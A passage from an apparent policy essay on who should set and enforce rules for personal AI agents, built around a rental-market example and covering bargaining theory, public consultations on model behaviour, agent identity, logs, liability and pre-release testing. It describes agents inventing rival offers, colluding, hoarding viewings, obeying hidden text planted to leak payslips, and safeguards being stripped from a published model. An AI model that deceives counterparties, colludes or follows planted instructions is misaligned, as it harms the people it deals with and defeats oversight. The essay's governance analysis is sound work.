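A narrower version of the premise would give a say only to those whom a rule binds. Ms Hale would qualify, since her own agent has to comply. The neighbours wouldn't, because the council doesn't require them to do anything. But a rule that allows Piotr's agent to arrange holiday lets without telling the neighbours determines what they have to live with, and they can't escape it by refusing to use an agent. They have the least control over the result, so it would be odd if they also had the weakest claim to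 influence it.

The second premise is easier to defend. An invented offer can cost Ms Hale £30 a month, and an agent that hoards viewings can keep a nurse from seeing a flat. But the argument gives outsiders no claim over provisions that barely affect anyone but the user, such as the format of an approval card.

### Replies from the council

The council could answer that its standard is voluntary, since no law requires a provider to adopt it or a landlord to use a website that enforces it. Buchanan and Keohane consider a similar defence of the WTO. Poor countries formally agree to join, but staying out would harm them so much that their consent is hardly voluntary. Ms Hale is in much the same position if every large website applies the standard. The defence works better early on, when a few companies are trying out a draft and everyone else can ignore it, but it no longer holds once the standard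 succeeds and every agent has to meet it.

Another answer is that unhappy users can switch providers, but that never helped Ms Hale or the neighbours. Under a common standard it doesn't help Dana much either. She may find a cheaper or more skilful agent, but it will have to follow the same rules.

The council has a stronger case when it appeals to speed and expertise. Suppose researchers discover that a new kind of hidden text makes landlords' agents forward applicants' payslips. Blocking it shouldn't have to wait for a citizens' panel. The council could issue an emergency rule that expires after six months unless a more representative body confirms it. Expertise is also a reason to leave many technical choices to engineers, but not the question of whether neighbours deserve notice, because knowing how to send a notice doesn't qualify them to decide who should get one. The medical and safety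 standards that Chai and Railton cite came from broad deliberation, without a few companies or governments dominating it, so expert rules and wide participation can coexist.

Finally, elected governments can delegate decisions. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni, in *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU*, report Scharpf's observation that all advanced democracies justifiably leave some decisions to constitutional courts, central banks, prosecutors and technical agencies. If Parliament asked an expert body to write rules for letting agents, the neighbours would be represented through their MPs. This is a good defence of that body, but it doesn't apply to the council, because nobody delegated anything to the council.

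Buchanan and Keohane observe that delegation weakens voters' influence with each link it adds between them and officials, until it means very little to say that the public consented. Democratic governments also tend to neglect foreigners. An American agency could write excellent rules for a Californian provider without considering how they affect a landlord in Manchester. A delegated body would be easier to defend if the legislature set its goals, could overrule it and required it to consult the people affected, including those abroad.

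These replies therefore don't refute the argument, but it shows only that the council lacks something, not that Ms Hale may ignore a sensible ban on invented offers or that every technical committee needs a delegate from her street.

### How bargaining power gets into the rules

Giving people a part in the negotiations doesn't ensure that they get fair terms. The mathematician John Nash explained part of the reason in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). If two parties can divide 100 units between them only by agreeing, Nash's solution is the division that maximises the product of their gains. Each party's gain is what it gets from the agreement minus what it would have had without one.

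If neither party gets anything without an agreement, a party that receives *x* gains *x* and the other gains 100 − *x*. The product *x*(100 − *x*) is highest at 50, so they divide the 100 equally. If one party would have 40 without an agreement, its gain from receiving *x* is only *x* − 40, and the product becomes (*x* − 40)(100 − *x*). This is zero at 40 and 100 and peaks halfway between, at 70. That party therefore gets 70, which is its 40 plus half of the remaining 60, and the other gets 30.

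The example assumes that each extra unit is worth the same to a party however much it already has. Nash showed that his solution is the only one that meets four conditions. It leaves no possible gain unused, it treats parties in identical positions the same, it doesn't depend on the units used to measure each party's satisfaction, and it doesn't change if someone removes options that the parties wouldn't have chosen. None of these conditions depends on how one party came to have the 40.

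For a single rent, that may be acceptable. If Dana and Ms Hale have no alternatives, any rent from £1,300 to £1,450 suits them both, and Nash's solution is £1,375. If another renter would pay Ms Hale £1,400, only £50 is left to share and the rent rises to £1,425. Dana may be disappointed, but Ms Hale has done nothing wrong by having another applicant.

This is more troubling when the parties are negotiating the rules themselves. If the company with 5,000 flats and the tenants' association fail to agree on limits to what landlords' agents may do, there are no limits, and the company goes on profiting from pressure tactics. That profit corresponds to the 40 in the earlier example. The more the company profits without rules, the more it can demand in return for accepting some, so the agreement preserves part of the advantage it was meant to restrict.

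A government can change this without writing the rules. It could announce that if the talks fail by June, it will impose limits worth 40 to the tenants and nothing to the company. The same calculation then gives the tenants 70. The parties still negotiate and may find solutions officials would have missed, but the company no longer gains by stalling.

The neighbours' position depends on whether the others need their agreement. If they don't, the company and the association can divide the whole 100 between themselves while the neighbours put up with the noise. If all three have to agree, and nobody gets anything otherwise, Nash's solution gives each of them a third. A veto therefore helps a weak party a lot, but it helps a strong party that prefers the status quo at least as much.

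### Do Not Track

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web, learned this from a browser setting called Do Not Track. The setting adds a short signal to each request a browser sends, asking the website not to track the user. In 2011, the W3C set up a working group to define the signal and say how websites should respond to it. Browser makers, advertising companies, privacy groups and academics all took part, so almost every side had a representative.

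The signal was simple, but the members couldn't agree on what it should require. Privacy groups wanted companies to collect much less data. Many advertisers were willing to stop showing targeted advertisements but wanted to keep collecting data for other purposes. In 2012, Microsoft announced that the next version of Internet Explorer would send the signal by default, and advertisers objected that a default did not express a user's choice. The Digital Advertising Alliance, which represented much of the American industry, left the talks in 2013. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted its work.

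The group had a good deal of input and throughput legitimacy but produced almost no output. Nash's example suggests why, since without an agreement advertisers could keep tracking people, while the privacy groups got nothing. The W3C also tries to work by consensus. Scharpf (1998) describes two ways to justify decisions among people whose interests diverge: seeking the widest possible agreement among those affected, or following the majority. Seeking agreement protects minorities from being overruled, but it equally protects anyone who profits from having no rule.

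A similar signal, Global Privacy Control, did better because California's privacy rules require many businesses to treat it as a request not to sell or share the user's data. In 2022, the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things. The engineering was much the same as before, but a company could no longer keep its old practices by refusing to agree.

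Talks about personal agents could fail in the same way. Everyone might accept that agents should "respect other applicants" but spend years disagreeing about whether that means releasing viewings within an hour or a week. Meanwhile, agents that hoard viewings would keep winning flats.

### Terms that ignore bargaining power

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls proposed removing bargaining power from the choice of principles by having people choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or place in society. Someone choosing rules for letting agents wouldn't know whether she was Dana, Ms Hale, the owner of 5,000 flats or the child in the bedroom below Piotr's. She couldn't hold out for 70, because she might be the one who gets 30.

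She would probably ban invented offers, since she might be the person they deceive, and require notice of holiday lets. But reasoning from behind the veil doesn't settle how many nights of holiday guests are too many. Rawls thought people in this position would give priority to the worst-off, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose whatever was best on average. If Piotr gained far more from holiday lets than the neighbours lost, these two views could lead to different rules.

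Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the veil of ignorance in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (2023). In five studies with 2,508 participants, people chose whether an AI assistant in a simple tree-harvesting game should help the worst-off member of a group or maximise the group's total harvest. People who didn't know their own position in the group were more likely to choose help for the worst-off. The stakes were small and the game was nothing like a housing market, but the studies suggest that people's choice of rules depends on whether they choose before learning their own position. Companies already know whether they will be landlords, so a real negotiation can't reproduce the veil.

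In *A Matter of Principle? AI Alignment as the Fair Treatment of Claims* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that we should align AI systems with principles that come from a fair process and that people can justify to one another. They say it isn't enough for a system to do what its user intends, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, because neither standard gives enough guidance when several parties want different things. People with other moral views may also have no reason to accept either standard.

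Nash's solution leaves out a neighbour who has nothing to offer and no veto. If the aim is instead to treat claims fairly, a child's need for sleep counts even though the child can't make Piotr any worse off. Someone still has to compare that need with Piotr's wish to pay his rent while he travels, because neither the veil nor the word "fair" automatically settles which matters more.

There is also a risk that a company will imagine what other people would accept instead of asking them. It could report that it had considered everyone's claims behind a veil of ignorance and found that its own draft was best. Imagining other people's views is a useful check on a draft, but those people know things about their circumstances that the company doesn't, and they may not agree with the views it attributes to them.

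### Who could speak for the people affected

Consumer bodies are the easiest to add to an existing committee. ANEC, an association that represents consumers in European standard-setting, already takes part in technical work at CEN and CENELEC, but national standards bodies cast the votes. Consumer bodies have staff who can follow a technical argument for years, which few renters could do. But they mainly represent buyers, so one might represent Dana well, Ms Hale poorly and the neighbours hardly at all. A committee on lettings would also need small landlords and residents.

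Elected legislatures represent the whole public and can compel companies to comply. England's ban on rental bidding has this advantage over anything the council could write. But legislatures are slow, voters rarely choose a candidate for her views on AI agents, and large companies lobby lawmakers. A legislature's authority also ends at its own border, while the same agent may work in fifty countries.

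A random citizens' panel is harder to lobby because nobody knows in advance who will be on it. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which had 99 randomly selected members and a chair, recommended liberalising the country's abortion law in 2017. Parliament then put the question to a referendum, and about 66% of voters approved the change in 2018. The assembly had time to hear evidence, but its authority came largely from the referendum. A panel on personal agents could similarly recommend rules to a legislature. It would need to include enough people who live beside holiday lets or rent out a single flat, since a random sample of 100 might include neither.

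User votes are less democratic than they sound. In 2012, Facebook asked its users to vote on changes to its policies, including an end to such votes. About 669,000 people voted, and roughly 88% opposed the changes. But the result would have been binding only if 30% of Facebook's billion or so users, about 300 million people, had voted, so the company went ahead. A lower threshold would have made the vote more meaningful, but people who didn't use Facebook would still have had no say. Similarly, users of flat-hunting agents could easily vote to let the agents lie to landlords, who would have no vote.

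Even if everyone could vote, it would be unclear how to count the votes of people with very different stakes. Lefkowitz (2016) concludes in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* that, on the philosopher Thomas Christiano's view of democracy, a law is illegitimate if people had equal votes on it despite unequal stakes. With equal votes, five households that lose sleep would always be outvoted by 500 people who might want a cheap weekend in Manchester. Yet to weight votes by stakes, someone would have to measure the stakes, and the company with 5,000 flats would surely say that it had the most at stake. Basic protections that no vote can remove, such as a right to be notified, would make this problem less serious.

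These methods can be combined. Laukkonen and colleagues prefer many legitimate centres of oversight to a single institution that decides everything. A legislature could set the short list of rules for all agents and leave the additional rules for lettings to a body in which renters, landlords and neighbours have seats. If that body failed to agree, the legislature's rule would apply, so no member could gain from a deadlock.

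### Asking the public how a model should behave

AI companies have already experimented with public input. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. The participants roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They voted on one another's statements through an online platform called Polis and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

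Anthropic kept statements with broad support in both main opinion groups, removed duplicates and reworded the rest as principles for training. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own list. The public's list put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in which list they used. They did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias in all nine social categories tested.

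This was a research project, and Anthropic didn't adopt the public's list for its products. In 2024 it did add one principle from the project, on being accessible to people with disabilities, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. So the public could influence both the questions and the answers, but the company decided how much of the public's input reached its customers.

After pilot studies with around 1,000 people, OpenAI published a larger account in August 2025 of how public views could change its Model Spec. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes about 1,000 participants who lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each looked at between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI chose the prompts, and the participants didn't review the Spec itself.

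To compare people's views with the Spec, OpenAI asked an AI model to rank the same answers according to the Spec's text. The participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Some of this agreement may be due to OpenAI having already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences.

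OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model proposed new wording and tested whether it would bring the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals, and a model checked whether people's explanations supported them. The researcher caught some things the model missed, such as what participants would want when someone hinted at suicide. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. The participants never saw the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their own views in them.

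The process changed the text of the Spec, but unlike Anthropic, OpenAI didn't report testing how the changes affected its models' behaviour. OpenAI also acknowledges that the process may not confer enough legitimacy, because people may find its many automated parts hard to interpret.

OpenAI is less likely to adopt a change the higher it would rank in the chain of command. This is the most important detail for a baseline standard, because it means the public had the least influence over hard rules, the kind of rule that Ms Hale and the neighbours most need. The study also recorded what individuals thought of single answers, without asking them to consider wider social effects. A participant might approve a message that wins someone a flat without considering what would happen if every agent sent it.

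Both projects were useful consultations, and showed that 1,000 people with no training can produce opinions specific enough to change a model or its rules. But consultation gives people less power than representation. Participants could not block a decision, demand an explanation or return the following year to see what had happened.

### Agents that negotiate the rules

Personal agents might make wider participation practical. Reisman and Whitt (2024), in *New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy*, argue that developers can't design one system that serves everybody's values, and have no legitimate authority to try. Reisman and Whitt propose that agents faithfully serve individuals and communities, and that wider alignment emerge as those agents negotiate. They draw partly on the idea that social media users could choose their own tools to filter what they see instead of relying on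 the platform's.

For the lettings rules, each person's agent would learn what that person cared about and bargain over the text. The family downstairs wouldn't have to attend twenty evening meetings. Their agent could accept thirty nights of holiday guests a year in return for quiet after ten, and other agents could look for a rule that suited more people. This would give far more detail about what people want than a vote for or against a finished draft.

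It would also bring every inequality between agents into the rule-making and leave out people who have no agent. The company could register 5,000 agents unless each principal had only one voice, and it would keep its 40 even if everyone's agents were identical. Negotiation between loyal agents shows what people will settle for given their positions, but part of the argument for representation was that some of those positions are unfair.

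Providers also have a conflict of interest, because the standard would restrict them and they build the agents that would negotiate it. A small bias towards weaker rules, repeated in millions of agents, could decide the outcome without any single user noticing. Independent testers would need to check the agents for this bias before any such negotiation.

More radically, Chai and Railton suggest that in the longer term AI agents should take a growing part, in their own right, in decisions that affect them. They doubt that highly capable agents would go on cooperating with people who gave them no standing. The practical problem for today's personal agents is that people mostly set their goals, so giving Dana's agent its own vote would in effect give Dana or the agent's provider a second vote.

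Software can help people negotiate without representing them. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator with more than 5,000 people in Britain (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Small groups wrote down their opinions on political questions, and the mediator drafted statements that the whole group might endorse. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, but they still criticised the drafts and chose between them themselves. An agent could similarly help the family downstairs by explaining the council's draft, recording their objections and suggesting better wording. The family would still decide whether thirty nights is too many.

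## How a standard can be enforced

Whoever writes the standard, someone has to act when an agent breaks it. Suppose Dana's agent falsely tells Ms Hale that another landlord has offered Dana a flat for £1,320 a month. Ms Hale believes it and lets her flat to Dana for £1,380 a month instead of £1,400, which saves Dana £200 over her ten-month stay.

If Ms Hale finds out, someone first has to trace the message to the agent, its provider and Dana. Someone then has to judge whether it broke the rule. Dana may have ordered the lie, the agent may have made it up, or the agent may have mistaken an advertisement for an offer, so the judge needs to see the instructions as well as the message. Enforcement also needs a penalty, which requires a person or company with something to lose and a body with the power to take it away.

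The last step is to correct the agent. Fining Dana doesn't change the model, which could tell another landlord the same lie. Somebody who can change or withdraw the model has to find the cause of the lie and test the repair. Chan and colleagues also suggest "rollbacks", systems that void or undo an agent's actions. This is easy for a viewing but hard for a tenancy once someone lives in the flat.

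### Identifiers, permissions and logs

An agent ID is, at minimum, a unique identifier for one instance of an agent, like an aircraft's tail number. Chan and colleagues suggest it could also carry certificates and link an agent to any sub-agents it creates to share the work. Today's website sign-in tokens can't do this because each works with only one service and they don't cover messages between agents.

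A signed permission shows what the principal allowed, but it becomes harder to check when one agent passes a task to a second, which passes part of it to a third. Each permission in the chain should be narrower than the one before, but *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) found no standard in use for verifying a whole chain. It also notes that a credential can establish what an agent is without guaranteeing what it will do, since the same model can respond differently to the same input.

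Investigators therefore also need a log of what the agent did. Dana would need one if her agent paid a deposit on a flat near the wrong hospital. A bank may currently see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

Ms Hale's agent can keep the signed message about the invented offer, so the sender can't later deny sending it. But only Dana's provider has a record of her instructions and the agent's steps, and the provider may be to blame. The sealed logs that would help investigators find collusion should therefore also record the principal's instructions, in a form the provider can't secretly alter. The provider should have to give the relevant part to whoever judges the complaint.

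### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, distinguishes two ways to identify an agent. "Thin" identity links an agent's actions to a human principal, in this case Dana. "Thick" identity picks out the agent itself as a persistent unit with stable goals, which the law could reward or punish directly.

They think thin identity isn't enough, because the person behind an agent may be abroad, penniless or impossible to find. Even a careful principal can't foresee every decision an agent makes, and reviewing them all would defeat the purpose of having an agent. They compare the agent to an employee who commits a murder at work. The law sometimes holds the employer liable, but it also punishes the employee, who could most easily have prevented it.

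An AI agent can be hard to punish because it can copy itself, use other companies' models and disappear. Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and it would sign its actions with a digital certificate. The AI systems would need money and computing power to pursue any goal, so they would have a reason to avoid fines and to share control only with systems that had the same goals.

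This fits an agent that runs a business for months on its own budget better than it fits Dana's. Dana sets her agent's goal, and any money it spends is hers. She or the provider would have to pay any fine on the agent, and if a court ordered the agent shut down, the provider could start an identical one within seconds. An algorithmic corporation could also hold too little money to pay for the harm it caused. Arbel and colleagues expect people to refuse important deals with such a corporation, but Piotr's neighbours can't do that because nobody is offering them a deal.

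Thin identity is therefore the more urgent need for personal agents. Recording which version of an agent acted also helps. If forty landlords complain about forty renters who all used the same version, the fault is probably in the agent.

### The cost to privacy

An ID that stayed the same everywhere would let companies combine their records of Dana's searches, offers and appointments. Chan and colleagues warn that leaked records could also help attackers choose targets and learn which websites an agent visits, so that they could plant instructions for it there. Losing anonymity can itself be dangerous, for instance for a renter hiding from a violent former partner.

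Chan and colleagues propose the main remedy, a trusted intermediary that would release Dana's name only under set conditions, much as an internet provider may identify a customer in a criminal investigation. Arbel and colleagues compare this to paying by card. The shop checks that the card is valid, but the bank discloses who holds it only if a legal process compels it to.

The intermediary could also give Dana's agent a different identifier for each website. The company with 5,000 flats could then tell if she had booked the same viewing twice, but it couldn't match her visits with those on another site. The intermediary could still link all the identifiers to Dana, which would make its records attractive to thieves and prying governments. It should therefore keep as little data as possible, and an independent body should decide when it has to reveal a name.

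### How large a penalty has to be

Attribution matters partly because the less often enforcers can attribute a lie, the larger the penalty must be to deter it. Suppose a renter gains £200 by lying, and enforcers detect and attribute 5% of such lies. The penalty must exceed £4,000, because a 5% chance of paying £4,000 costs the renter £200 on average. In general, the penalty must exceed the gain divided by the chance of having to pay. A £500 penalty would deter the same lie only if more than 40% of such lies were penalised.

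The calculation assumes that renters know the odds, care only about money and keep the £200 even if they are caught. If they also have to return the £200, the necessary penalty falls slightly, to £3,800. Compensation alone barely deters lying, because a renter with a 5% chance of having to repay £200 expects to lose only £10.

Many people would find a £4,000 penalty for a £200 lie excessive, and Dana might be unable to pay it. Raising the chance of a penalty is usually better. The 5% chance might arise because landlords discover one lie in eight and can attribute 40% of those. If they could attribute every lie they discovered, the chance would rise to 12.5% and a penalty just above £1,600 would be enough.

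Enforcers could also look for lies themselves by posing as landlords, much as inspectors make test purchases in shops. Or the standard could require an agent that mentions a rival offer to attach a confirmation signed by the other landlord or her agent. Ms Hale could then ignore any rival offer without one. This would prevent most invented offers without punishing anyone, though it would inconvenience renters who received a real offer by phone.

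Large penalties also make mistakes more serious. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 negotiations include an invented offer. An automated check catches five of them but wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900, so 99 of the 104 renters it flags are innocent. Such a check might be good enough to start an investigation, but not to impose a £4,000 penalty without a hearing.

### Who should pay

*Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Steven Shavell, 1987) offers the principle that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to agents. If several parties can each reduce the harm, a rule that spares one leaves that party with too little reason to take care.

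Penalising principals gives Dana a reason not to ask her agent to lie. But if she is liable only for what she explicitly requests, she can give a vague instruction and hope the agent gets her what she wants, like the people who set a dial towards profit in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues. Holding her liable for everything the agent does would be unfair, however. Negligence in UK law depends on what a person could reasonably have foreseen, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt. The paper predicts that users' liability will become more relevant as the risks of agents become better known.

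The provider can do more than Dana, because it can correct the agent for every user at once. A smaller penalty may also be enough to deter it. If a lie worth £200 to Dana brings her provider only £5 in extra business, a penalty just over £100 removes the provider's expected gain, even if it has only a 5% chance of having to pay. But the provider would gain more if renters paid extra for an agent that lied well. A provider that feared liability might also make its agent too cautious to mention real offers.

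*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two legal grounds for holding providers responsible. Product liability can make a company pay for harm from a defective design, and unjust enrichment lets a court take away profits that a company made unfairly at other people's expense. Neither is certain to help Ms Hale. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that product liability is hard to apply to the provider of a defective model, and that contracts divide losses between companies without covering the person harmed.

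Rental websites could also be held liable. They see many offers and could require confirmations, but a website that had to pay for every lie an agent told might exclude agents altogether. It would be safer to make a website liable only if it failed to check credentials or ignored complaints. Fining the agent makes little sense while it has no money of its own.

Fault can also be shared. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer whose design prevents users from seeing what sub-agents do can't blame those users for failing to intervene. If a user gives a malicious instruction, most of the responsibility may shift to the user, but the developer may still be partly liable for making the tool so easy to misuse.

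The provider could compensate Ms Hale first, then recover the money from Dana if the log shows that she asked for the lie. Ms Hale would have a solvent company to claim from, the provider would have a reason to keep good logs, and Dana would still have a reason not to ask. Since the provider would gain by blaming Dana, someone independent would have to read the log.

Responsibility for collusion is harder to divide. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) raises the case of a purchasing agent that looks for the lowest price and agrees with other buyers' agents on the most they will pay suppliers. Perhaps none of the buyers asked for this. Holding each provider responsible for what its own agent agreed to would avoid a long argument about which agent suggested the price limit.

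### Comparing the enforcers

| Enforcer | Reach | Speed | Likely error | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts and regulators | Anyone in the jurisdiction | Months or years | Missing small or hidden breaches | Strong |
| Certifiers and auditors | Providers that want or need a certificate | Before launch, then at intervals | Approving a bad agent | Depends on the scheme |
| Insurers | Principals and providers with a policy | After a claim or at renewal | Ignoring harm that produces no claims | Complaint or lawsuit |
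| Payment networks | Payments on their network | Days to months | Believing a false dispute | Under the network's own rules |
| Services that refuse access | Agents that need the service | Immediate | Blocking honest agents | Often none |

Courts and regulators are the only enforcers in the table that can reach people who never agreed to anything, and they have the best procedures for correcting mistakes. Ms Hale is unlikely to sue over £200, but a regulator could combine thousands of similar complaints into one case against the provider. Either way, the result may depend on the records. Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* predicts that in many disputes about agents, whoever can't prove their version of events will bear the loss.

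#### Certification and California's new laws

Certification can enforce a standard before anyone suffers harm, but only if the certifier checks for compliance. Chan and colleagues describe TrustARC, formerly TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them. One study found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without. Careless website operators had more reason to seek a certificate, and the weak checks let them get one.

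California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". Clients may pay these auditors, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must also consult consumer and labour groups, among others, but only "as appropriate".

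The second law provides for a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, unregistered auditors may not sell or conduct the audits the law covers. Registered auditors will have to meet independence standards, and people will be able to report misconduct.

SB 813 defines AI broadly enough to include personal agents, but it doesn't require anyone to have one audited, and the bill's sponsor calls the framework voluntary in a California State Senate press release. The law defines a covered audit as one that examines the controls a system needs to comply with state law. An auditor might therefore check whether an agent has safeguards against illegal deception, but a rule about releasing unwanted viewings would fall outside that definition unless California made it law. If someone sues over harm from an agent, an audit under the new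 standards will be relevant evidence but won't settle the case.

#### Insurance

*The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for an economy of autonomous agents, considers requiring all agents to carry liability insurance. Insurers would compete to offer it, and could charge more for agents with a poor record or insist on tests. Insurance would also help victims when the person responsible has no money.

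However, an insurer loses money only when someone makes a successful claim. If 95% of invented offers never lead to a successful claim, the insurer has little reason to care about them. Dana would also have less reason to be careful if every user paid the same premium. The paper also suggests that agents post a deposit that pays for any damage. A £4,000 deposit would be a strong deterrent, but it would prevent many renters from using an agent.

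#### Chargebacks

A chargeback lets a cardholder's bank take a disputed payment back from the shop. This protects the person who pays, so it can't help Ms Hale, who received the rent and was deceived about how much to ask for.

It doesn't always protect the payer either. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains that under the US rules for electronic transfers, a consumer who gives an agent her credentials is presumed to have authorised its payments, even those she didn't intend. The credit card rules make it easier for her to dispute charges for goods that she didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed, and the shop usually bears the loss. Greenwood, in *Disputes and friendly fraud in agentic commerce*, says there is no settled rule on who is responsible for an agent's mistaken purchase, and warns that this may encourage customers who regret a purchase to blame their agent.

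The networks' power over providers may matter more. Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register, verify users' instructions, enforce spending limits and keep records, according to Mondaq. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce* reports that American Express has promised to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents. A network could threaten to remove a provider whose agents repeatedly deceived people, though its rules now mainly concern payments.

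#### Refusing access

Services can act fastest, as Amazon and JPMorgan Chase showed when they blocked outside agents. A letting website could suspend an agent within minutes of a complaint, long before a court could hear the case. But it might suspend the agent by mistake, or because it prefers to exclude agents that bargain well. Pattison and colleagues call for services to give reasons and keep their limits on agents proportionate. A standard could also require a quick appeal to someone outside the company. Except in emergencies, it could require the website to start with a warning, as in the Institutional AI test.

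### What tests before release can establish

Testers can have an agent negotiate with hundreds of simulated landlords and count how often it invents an offer, follows a hidden instruction or reveals its principal's limit. They can also check whether it lies on request, and whether a new version is better than the last. This evidence is useful, and it may be all that is available before an agent deals with real people.

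Even a clean test record can't rule out occasional lying. An agent that lied in 1% of negotiations would have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent tests without lying. If people then used it for a million negotiations, it would lie in about 10,000 of them.

More tests would reduce that problem, but testing would still differ from real use. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, that one example can prove an agent can do something, but no number of tests can prove that it can't. An agent may also behave differently when the incentives change after release. Dana's own instructions are one such change, because the testers never saw them.

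Tests also go out of date. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes its tests alongside a handful of other agents, then six months later has to compete with dozens for scarce slots. It might never have hoarded bookings during the tests because it had no need to.

Testing agents one at a time also misses problems that arise only between agents, such as collusion. Reid and colleagues suggest shared test environments where different organisations enter their own agents. A letting website could ask providers to take part before admitting their agents. These shared tests wouldn't reproduce every real negotiation, so the standard would also need random log checks after release and new tests whenever the model changed substantially.

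### Agents that no provider controls

Most of these methods assume that a provider can keep logs, pass tests and correct the model. But several companies publish capable models that anyone can download, change and run on their own computer. Arbel and colleagues mention that members of the public removed most of the safeguards from a published OpenAI model. If Dana ran an agent on a model like that, no company could see what it did or withdraw it.

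Banning such models would stop some abuse, but it would remove the agents that Kapoor and colleagues hope will free people from large platforms. It would also come too late for models people have already copied. Legal responsibility is a partial answer. Someone who changes a model and runs it herself has taken over the provider's role, so she could bear the provider's liability as well as the principal's. That still requires someone to detect the lie and trace it to her.

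The other reply is to enforce the standard through the services that agents connect to. An agent on Dana's own computer still needs a letting website to find flats and a payment network to pay a deposit. Both services could refuse any agent without a valid credential, much as the police can stop a car without number plates. The credential would link the agent to Dana, even if no company had built or tested it.

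Some rules would work even if the agent was designed to break them, because the service it connects to can enforce them. For example, a website can cap each applicant's viewings and reject any rival offer that lacks a signed confirmation.

Other rules are much harder to enforce this way. A website's operator can't easily tell whether a landlord's agent is pressuring a nervous renter, and won't see a private agreement between Dana's agent and Piotr's to stop bidding against each other. People can also avoid the checks by letting an agent pass as a human visitor or by copying its words into an ordinary email. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can reliably make agents declare themselves, and that the puzzles websites use to identify humans are increasingly ineffective.

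Enforcement at the point of connection would also give large companies more power over which agents people can use. This would be safer if websites had to accept every valid credential and people who run their own agents could get one by proving their identity and accepting liability. The credential would not be proof that an agent was honest, because the person running it could change the model afterward.

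### Shared infrastructure and the people who stay outside it

In August 2026, Reid and colleagues set out how organisations might manage agents that deal with one another. They distinguish three situations: one organisation controls all the agents, several organisations operate under agreed rules, or agents meet in the open with no common authority. A letting website with rules for every agent is an example of the second situation, and an email from Dana's agent to an unknown landlord's agent is an example of the third.

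In open environments, an organisation can limit its agent to a few narrow tasks, or it can let the agent do more and join "polycentric governance", in which several independent authorities coexist. Participation is voluntary. A participating agent connects to shared services such as identity registries and reputation systems, looks for other agents that follow the same standards, and verifies that they do. It should still treat other agents as potentially hostile.

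Much of this infrastructure doesn't exist yet. The technical standards for digital credentials are mature, but no widely trusted body issues credentials to agents. Companies can issue them to their own agents but have no reason to issue them to anyone else's, so people who run an agent themselves have no comparable source. Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues security certificates to websites and became almost universal. They suggest that a standards body with government funding might be best placed to start something similar for agents, but none has done so. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* argued in 2024 that regulators couldn't build such infrastructure alone and that private companies would have to build much of it.

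Revoking a credential is also difficult without a central authority, because there is no reliable way to notify everyone who might check it. Credentials could expire quickly instead, but an agent that runs for months would then have to keep renewing its own. One person can also game a reputation system by creating many agents that praise each other. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents.

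The framework is mainly for organisations. It assumes an organisation governs at least one of the agents in a dealing, and leaves dealings between two personal agents to future work. It would cover the company with 5,000 flats, but probably not Dana and Piotr. It also describes gaps that governments might need to fill, but doesn't recommend any policy.

Arbel and colleagues think voluntary participation won't be enough, for four reasons. Some agents harm people who never chose to deal with them. Some agents will present false credentials, which will fool people who don't know how to check them. Sometimes both sides of a deal want to stay anonymous, as when they trade in illegal goods. And some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with, because checking costs money and may drive away customers.

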